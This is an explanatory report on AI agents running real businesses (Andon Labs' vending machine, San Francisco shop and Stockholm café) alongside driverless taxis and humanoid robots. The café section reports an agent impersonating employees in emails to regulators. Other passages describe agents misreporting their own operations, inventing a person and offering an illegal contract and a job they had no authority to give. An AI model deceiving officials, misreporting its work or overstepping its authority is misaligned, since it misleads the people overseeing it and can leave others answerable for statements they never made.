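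The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) then objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's suspension. Boyd's office set up a joint working group with the board, and has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and tightened the conditions for the second phase. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before it can move on, rather than 250 in total.

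Getting a state to set aside a licensing rule is much harder than filling in a form, and here people did it by negotiating with other people. But nobody tried giving the job to an AI. A current model could probably have drafted the proposal and might have predicted the board's complaint. The company would still have had to make the promises, because the state can hold a company to them.

An AI agent may fail to persuade an official because it lacks skill or because the official prefers to deal with a person. For example, it might misjudge what worries a hygiene inspector, a problem that a better model may fix. The inspector might also refuse to discuss the kitchen with software at all. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving officials the same written case under a person's name and under an AI's. A city could remove most of the need for persuasion by publishing exact rules for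 pavement tables and approving every application that met them.

### Where AI has the advantage

Much bureaucratic work depends more on patience and knowledge of the rules than on charm. A clerk may know one department's regulations well, while an agent can check a café's plans against the food, building and licensing rules together, and repeat the check whenever the plans change, without getting bored. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says its system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. Utah's office has heard that the service offers immediate feedback, works in several languages and sometimes takes a fuller medical history than usual. These reports are anecdotal, and after about three months the office had no robust evidence of benefits.

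Institutions are also starting to use AI to review the requests they receive. *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026, as part of a federal push for more AI in insurance decisions. Iowa's law lets an insurer's AI do the initial review of a request, so one AI could prepare a request and another could approve it. Suppose an insurer's AI approves 80 of every 100 requests and sends the other 20 to clinicians. If better-prepared requests raise the approvals to 95, the clinicians' caseload falls by three-quarters, even though the law still reserves the same step for them.

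Some governments may go further and license the AI itself. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to do this for medical services. Utah has presented its medical board with long-term options that include a licence modelled on a physician's, with federally evaluated training followed by a state-monitored "digital residency". Utah has also authorised a pilot in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to diagnose and treat mild acne, though two doctors must approve every prescription at first. The state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

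Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urge the board to oppose letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's review until independent evidence shows that this is safe and effective. Utah has both loosened and tightened its requirements for human judgement. In the same year that Doctronic's service opened, the state passed a law requiring anyone who reviews an insurer's refusal to use independent medical judgement. Its AI office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. On that principle, human review should end for routine blood-pressure prescriptions long before it ends for decisions to refuse cancer treatment.

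## What happened when AI agents ran a shop and a café?

The shop and the café both lost money. Their agents found suppliers, hired staff and dealt with some officials, but they forgot their own rules and ordered food that nobody could cook. People held the leases, employed the staff and did the physical work. A smaller business, a few office vending machines, mostly stopped losing money once its agent had better models, better tools and set procedures.

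Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run and studies the results, set up all three. It began with Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, an easier task than dealing with real customers. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to outperform the human baseline, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account.

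### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first real test, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, send emails within the experiment and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

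Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

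It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then started again within days. At the end of March it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

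The business lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop. Anthropic thought the model's training to be helpful had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for, but that better instructions and tools could fix many of the mistakes.

### How the vending business stopped losing money

Anthropic described the second phase that December in a follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

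One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Customers generally paid more and waited longer as a result, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic compares this rule to the procedures and checklists of a bureaucracy, which help workers avoid repeating past mistakes.

Adding an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash was a poor check on Claudius's decisions because it used the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which only designed and ordered branded merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

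It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions during the same period, and employees were getting tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the profits account for computing costs and the time people spent helping.

Claudius wasn't fully autonomous either. It couldn't pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. That person was an approver, in Feng and colleagues' terms. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers.

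Some of that trouble was legal. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, and neither agent raised a problem until another employee mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered the employee who had reported it a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone.

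Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know about the onion law, but most would know there is a minimum wage. Both rules are public, so an agent could look them up. The procedure that made Claudius check prices could also make it check the law before agreeing to a contract.

The agent had more trouble with customers who set out to cheat it. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test Claudius in their newsroom. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

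### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent called Luna, in April 2026. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given $100,000, internet access and a company credit card to open a profitable shop. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock (books, candles, prints, games and branded merchandise), set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It managed the shop by email and phone and watched it through security cameras.

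The company's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the three-year lease. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, Petersson said Luna "sometimes struggled" with legal matters such as permits. He didn't say whether Luna misunderstood the rules or whether the forms required a person, so this is weak evidence for either explanation.

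Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two full-time workers. Their contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). The workers greet customers and restock the shelves. One of them told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Even so, he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

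There is little independent evidence of how many of the shop's decisions people made. When someone online asked for records separating human decisions from the AI's, Luna replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It said it consulted "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertain strategy. But Luna isn't a reliable source on its own shop. According to Moneywise, it once explained to NBC why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed minutes later to say the shop didn't sell tea.

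Moneywise also reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that, less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna was predicting a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

The founders were right. In September, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The true loss may have been larger, because the published balance probably leaves out some of the wages or rent. Two full-time workers on $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months, and a fall of $40,000 seems too small to cover that plus rent, stock and furniture.

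### Dismissing a worker

In August, Andon Market fired an employee for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and, according to SFGate, had left their post and charged snacks to the store's card.

Stan's account shows that Luna had help reaching the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

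Luna needed Andon Labs to prompt it because it had forgotten the policy, a problem that better memory or an automatic reminder could fix. Even with a perfect memory, Luna would have needed Andon Labs to carry out the dismissal, because the company was the legal employer. The review also protected the worker, since someone could have stopped a dismissal based on a false record.

### A café in Stockholm

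Andon Labs said it chose Sweden for its next experiment partly to "add European bureaucracy" (quoted in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). It signed the lease and gave the premises to an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. The café opened on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Baristas made the coffee and received Mona's instructions over Slack.

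Mona handled much of the preparation well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. About 30 people applied to be a barista. Some had doctorates or backgrounds in technology, but Mona passed over them and interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee.

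Mona also applied for food permits and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Mona applied for the seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID, the electronic identity Swedes use to log in to banks and public services. Banks issue BankID to people, so a person has to log in to any service that requires it.

The permit still took more than one attempt. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona sent the police a sketch of the seating area without ever having seen the street, and the police returned it for revision. Mona eventually got the permit, but someone at the police had to spend time on a drawing that a barista could have corrected by checking it against the street.

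In its first two weeks, Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona could have written to the regulators openly as an AI agent. Using the employees' names instead was deceptive and could have made them answerable for statements they never made.

### Eggs, gloves and a locked door

Mona's worst problems were with stock. In the first week, it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

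On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. When an old order fell outside the window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. Grzelczak told a reporter for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) that Mona had become much more exacting, checking supplies down to the box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But when the reporter visited, the café had no buns because Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable.

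Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no door code, no key and nowhere to leave the boxes.

The baristas mostly carried out Mona's decisions, but they also changed some. Mona asked them to make sandwiches in advance, but agreed to stop after Grzelczak explained that the sandwiches went bad before anyone bought them. An employee of Andon Labs who lived nearby looked after the cash register and technical problems, though she rarely visited.

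The café took in about 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, but its costs were much higher. In June, a screen on the wall showed that only 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) remained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted in May that much of the early spending went on one-time set-up costs. But the café lost another 715 kronor on the morning of the June visit, and if it had lost that much every day, the remaining money would have run out in less than four weeks. It was still open in November, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money.

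By then, business had slowed to fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

### Which failures better models and tools fixed

The failures in the three businesses had different causes, and a better model would help with only some of them.

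| Failure | What the agent lacked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost in the vending business | Skill | Mostly stopped after Claudius could see its costs and had to check prices |
| Giving products away | Skill | Employees got fewer free items, but reporters still emptied the machine |
| Illegal onion contract and wage offer | Skill | Employees stepped in both times |
| Forgotten orders and attendance policy | Skill | GPT-5.5 checked stock more closely but still missed orders; Luna needed a reminder |
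| Sketch of an unseen street | Senses | Police returned it, and Mona later got the permit |
| Electrical cover mistaken for a coaster | Senses | Luna repeated the mistake |
| Signing leases, employing staff, using BankID | Legal standing | People had to provide it, whichever model was in charge |

Most of the expensive mistakes were failures of skill, and results from the vending business suggest that software and procedures can fix many of these without a person. A stock list that showed the gloves already in stock would prevent a second order of 3,000. Mona's early trouble with forgotten orders came from relying on the model's memory to track them, which an ordinary database does well.

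It is less clear which failures came from a lack of skill and which from a lack of senses. Mona couldn't see the street, but it could have asked a barista for a photo. A manager working from home couldn't have opened the door at 5 a.m. either, but would probably have arranged the delivery for a time when someone was there. In both cases, Mona failed partly because it didn't identify what it needed from people on site. Luna's mistake with the electrical cover is a clearer case of poor perception, because Luna had a photo and misread it.

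Legal standing caused fewer visible problems because Andon Labs provided it from the start. The founders signed the leases, and the company employed the staff and supplied the money. Without such a company behind it, an agent might never have reached the point of ordering supplies.

The emails in employees' names don't fit the table. Mona could write to the regulators and had a legitimate reason to do so, but it deceived them about who was writing. A more capable model might do this more convincingly. The remedy is to control what the agent may send. Willison argues that a person should approve outgoing messages that affect other people, and objects that the experiment took up the time of police and suppliers who never agreed to take part. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". The café's accounts don't include the time suppliers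 spent dealing with those emails.

### Could a person with AI have made a profit?

It is unknown whether a human-AI team would have run these businesses better, because Andon Labs ran no matched shop or café with a human manager. A fair comparison would need two similar premises with the same rent, starting money and AI model. At one of them, a person could change the agent's decisions, and their wages would count as a business expense. Comparing several pairs would be better, since a single café can fail because of its location.

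A person would almost certainly have prevented some of the waste. The baristas knew at once that they couldn't cook the eggs, and could have stopped the order if Mona had asked them first. But preventing waste wouldn't have made the café profitable in November. If each customer spent 100 kronor, ten purchases a day would bring in 1,000 kronor. That would pay one barista at most 125 kronor an hour for an eight-hour shift, with nothing left for rent or coffee beans. A human manager would have needed to find many more customers. A full menu might have made that possible, but nobody tested it.

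The technews summary reports that the shop and the café both have high rents and wage bills. Many new businesses with human managers also lose money in their first months, so losses alone don't show that an agent managed badly. The mistakes that staff and visitors described are better evidence, although journalists are more likely to report mistakes than routine tasks done correctly.

Publicity also makes the sales figures hard to interpret. Andon Market's website advertised the shop's appearance on the front page of the New York Times. Visitors to the café came partly for the novelty, which a human manager wouldn't have offered. The café sold 44,000 kronor's worth in its first two weeks, or about 3,100 a day, and ten customers in November would have had to spend 310 kronor each to match that daily figure. Sales probably fell a long way, partly because curiosity wore off and partly because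 menu items were missing.

Being an exhibit also had drawbacks. At Andon Market, SFGate's reporter had to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, from Luna by telephone, even though a clerk was at the counter. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The reporter thought the clerk could have sold the drink faster. In the hour before the attendant spoke to IEEE Spectrum, two other customers came in, and both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing. In the vending experiments, many customers deliberately tried to make the agent fail, which few customers of an ordinary shop would do.

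Andon Labs has an interest in the outcome too. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for outside users of Pion, the platform it uses to run these businesses. It says the agents have improved noticeably with each better model and expects the shop and café to make a profit eventually. Its accounts of the failures are frank, but neither business's finances support the forecast yet. The café's change of model wasn't a controlled test, because customers' curiosity was fading at the same time.

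Andon Labs has also tried some models newer than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on simpler businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and nobody was allowed to help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

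| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. The agents already had bank accounts and had no shelves to stock, so lacking a body or legal standing probably explains little of the losses. They may have been bad at finding customers, but 77 hours is a very short time to start a company. GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent so little. Doing almost nothing may be the best strategy over a few days, and the test included no human founders to show whether people would have done better.

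## How much physical work can AI do without human hands?

AI can drive taxis around mapped cities with only occasional advice from people, and it crashes less often than human drivers. Humanoid robots can make coffee and fetch goods in a shop, but it is unclear how much human help they need. Most work that involves handling materials in unfamiliar places still needs a person's hands.

### Why robots lag behind chatbots

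Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives several reasons to expect AI to automate mental work before physical work. Office work leaves documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. A plumber's work, for example, leaves no record of how hard they turned the wrench. Physical tasks also vary more and involve practical difficulties that don't arise on a screen.

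Mistakes make the data even more expensive. A programming agent can fail the same test a thousand times overnight and waste only computing time, but a robot learning to carry glasses by trial and error breaks some, and someone has to sweep up before it tries again. The robot can practise in a simulation instead, but then it learns about wet glass only what the simulation models correctly.

Every site is different too. A robot that has learned the layout of one café's kitchen will find the sockets, fridge and drain in different places in the next. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a similar problem with cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for.

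Finally, robots take time to build. Developers can run millions of copies of a model as soon as they have trained it, but Forethought estimates that building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even if a perfect one already existed. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

Better software could make up for some of this, because it could get far more work out of the machines that already exist. Forethought's rough calculation imagines humanoid robots with today's hardware, controlled as well as the most productive workers control their own bodies. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with such good control, twice as productively, so its work would be worth

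3 × 2 × $40,000 = $240,000 a year.

If the robot cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. After allowing for new factories and cheaper planning, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about control. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) mentions a report from January that humanoids worked about half as fast as people. At half an average worker's speed instead of twice, the robot's work would be worth 3 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $60,000 a year, and the robot would pay for itself in 20 months. That could still be a good investment, which may be why factories were buying humanoids.

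But the robot would be a bad investment if someone had to watch it. Three workers, one per shift, at $40,000 each would cost $120,000 a year, twice the value of what the robot produces. If the same three workers could look after ten robots, the cost would fall to $12,000 per robot. The number of machines one person can look after may therefore matter more than how fast each machine works.

Forethought's calculation also assumes the hardware is good enough and only the software is missing. This is doubtful for jobs that depend on touch, such as feeling whether a screw has caught its thread.

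### How a driverless taxi gets help

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on how many machines one person can look after. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The cars rely on remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise a machine or take it over when it cannot handle a situation.

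At Waymo, remote helpers only advise the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that nobody monitors the cars continuously. When a car's software is unsure what to do, it sends a helper a specific request for information, then decides whether to use the advice. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the helper is abroad.

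Waymo's remote helpers don't steer, brake or accelerate its cars. The one exception, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, is that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that they had done this only in training.

In February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This overstates how many cars each helper looked after, because many of the cars were parked or charging. The fleet drove about four million miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour, that would take about 200,000 hours. The helpers were on duty for 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, or about one hour for every 17 hours of driving.

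The fleet also provided about 400,000 rides a week, or less than two minutes of helper time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. If Waymo kept the same ratio of helpers to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 on duty.

These figures set a limit on how much help the cars get, but they don't show how often the cars request it. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for that information, and all seven refused to give it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A fall in requests per mile would be good evidence that the cars were becoming less dependent on people, but growth in both the fleet and the number of helpers would not be.

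Advice can also make a car drive worse. According to the senator's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a helper. The companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's software acted on it in this case.

Driverless taxis also need some human hands. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) points out that people at the depots vacuum the cars and plug them in to charge. Remote assistance staff can't do either job, or change a flat tyre.

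### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's own analysis found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found the same.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
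| Crashes a driver would normally report to police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes causing any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

By Waymo's count, its cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

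Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies must report minor crashes that ordinary drivers don't. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes in its sample were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. In its own analysis, Waymo instead raises the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes and adjusts them for the streets its cars use most.

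IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but this isn't directly comparable with the IIHS figure because the two cover different years and kinds of crash.

Many of the remaining crashes may be hard for Waymo to prevent. Nearly half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. IIHS found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

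Both results come from favourable conditions. Waymo's analysis excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in its data drove only on previously mapped urban roads. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober professional would be harder to beat. The results include any effects of the remote helpers' advice, good and bad, so they don't show how the cars would do without it.

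Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars outperform the average driver on these streets. An independent group used a different method and reached nearly the same figure for injury crashes as the company.

### Why constant supervision works less well

In many ordinary cars, driver-assistance systems steer within a lane and control the speed, while a person watches the road throughout and takes over when necessary. This is a centaur team because the driver can override any decision. Such a team might seem safer than a machine alone.

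There is little evidence that this kind of supervised automation prevents crashes. IIHS (2024) studied BMW and Nissan cars and found no clear benefit beyond that of simpler safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which act only when a crash is likely.

Nissan cars with lane centring had fewer front-to-rear crashes, but lane centring may not be the reason. Compared with cars that had no crash-avoidance features, these crashes were 54% less common in cars with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and 62% less common in cars that also had lane centring. The apparent benefit was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for lane centring, as on fast ones. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with lane centring were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the difference.

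The cars were 5 to 11 years old when IIHS published the study, and newer systems can do much more. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, though it still needs constant supervision. Tesla says that cars using it have one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that Tesla's methods understate crashes. *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that two senators have asked the federal regulator to examine the figures. Until someone independent examines them, the figures are weak evidence for either side.

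Tesla also runs taxis, which at first had a safety monitor in the front seat. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, which it put at eight times the human rate. That multiple is probably too high, because the human figure leaves out many minor crashes.

Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January. According to Motorhead, Tesla's driverless taxis then had 24 crashes in nearly two million miles, or about one every 80,000 miles. The software also changed and the numbers are small, so this doesn't show that the monitors caused crashes. But even with monitors, the earlier taxis were less safe than ordinary drivers.

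Remote driving also seems risky. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, and Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a crash with a remote operator driving.

So far, driverless cars with occasional remote advice have a better-documented safety record than cars with constant supervision. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision, because Waymo's cars have different sensors and software from a BMW and work in areas Waymo chose.

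The timing of human help may explain some of the difference. A supervising driver has to notice a mistake and correct it within a second or two, possibly after an uneventful hour. IIHS warns that this monotony wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust the system too much. A remote helper instead starts with a specific question, much like someone reviewing only the doubtful steps of the permit application, which worked better than reviewing every step.

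A car can request human help only if it detects that it is uncertain. If it classifies a closed road as open with high confidence, it won't send a request. A person in the car can catch some of these errors, which makes supervision more useful when a system is new. In July 2026, Waymo was still testing its new Hyundai cars with a specialist on board, before letting them drive alone.

### Six robots in a Shanghai shop

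Unlike a taxi, which is built for one job, general-purpose robots are meant to do many jobs in places designed for people. On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Agibot put six of its G2 humanoids to work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store that was open to customers.

TechSpot reports that the robots completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 retrievals and deliveries of goods, and 147 coffees. They also stocked shelves, prepared hot food and cleared rubbish. People made the work harder on purpose by putting obstacles in their way, asking for sugar-free Coke instead of regular, and shaking a container while a robot tried to pick food out of it.

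Greetings made up 39% of the tasks and required little physical handling. The other 1,047 tasks average about seven an hour for each robot. That is slow for a shop worker at lunchtime, though the robots may have had little to do overnight.

Four robots passed Agibot's assessment and two failed. The robot that patrolled the shelves didn't take enough initiative in checking and refilling them, and couldn't keep up with sales. The cleaning robot found a full bin one night, left its route and ended up outside the shop.

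A full bin is an ordinary problem, and a new employee would have changed the bag or asked where the bags were. A remote helper could have told the robot what to do, but only if the robot had stopped and signalled for help. Like the overconfident car, it apparently didn't detect that it needed help. Advice wouldn't help a slow robot keep up with sales, though.

The trial was a livestreamed publicity event, and the reports don't include whether the robots needed charging breaks, repairs or human assistance, so it is hard to judge how autonomous they were. The trial was impressive if one technician stepped in twice all night, but it mainly showed that the hardware works if several people were operating the robots remotely. The number of interventions per robot-hour would be more informative than the number of tasks.

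Rules can also keep robots out of places where they could work. TechSpot reports that South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoids will share factory space with people, under an exemption from rules that require safety barriers. A more dexterous robot would still need the exemption. The farm-equipment maker AGCO plans to bring humanoids into its Kansas factory in 2027, and says they will help its workers rather than replace them.

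### Can AI make up for untrained hands?

If robots aren't good enough, AI can direct people to do the work instead. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automated factories, and thinks it could raise physical output about tenfold. An early trial of AI advice found a much smaller benefit, if any.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

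The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

AI seems to have helped people get further before they failed. A larger share of the AI group succeeded on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

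The problem was partly the models' knowledge, not only the participants' unskilled hands. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, an error newer models may no longer make. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. A video shows how to hold an instrument and how fast to move it, which is hard to explain in text. Most participants in the AI group uploaded photos for the models to analyse, but a photo of cloudy liquid may not show what the person did wrong an hour earlier.

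The trial measured augmentation but couldn't usefully test synergy, since a model without a body would have scored zero. It also tested AI advice rather than AI-directed labour, because participants decided when to ask and whether to listen. Novices might benefit more from practice, or from an AI that watched every movement through a camera and corrected it immediately. Experienced technicians already know how to handle the equipment, so they might need only the information that the models can provide.

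### A robot dog and a beach ball

AI has improved much faster at the software side of physical work. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team had access to Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team finished more tasks and took about half as long. The model it used, Claude Opus 4.1, couldn't do the tasks by itself and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

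*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a follow-up published the next June, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The model had to connect to the robot's camera and distance sensor, track the robot's position, and write programs to control it and detect the ball.

| | Time for the four tasks that both teams had completed |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
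| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The model was about 19 times faster than the team with the older Claude. It took about 12 minutes on all five tasks that this team had completed, compared with the team's 264, and wrote a tenth as much code. A researcher had to plug the laptop into the robot by hand. The researcher also typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. All of these jobs took little skill.

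No team used Opus 4.7, so this was not a fair test of whether a person still adds anything. A person might have slowed the newer model down on the programming, but could probably have helped with the final task.

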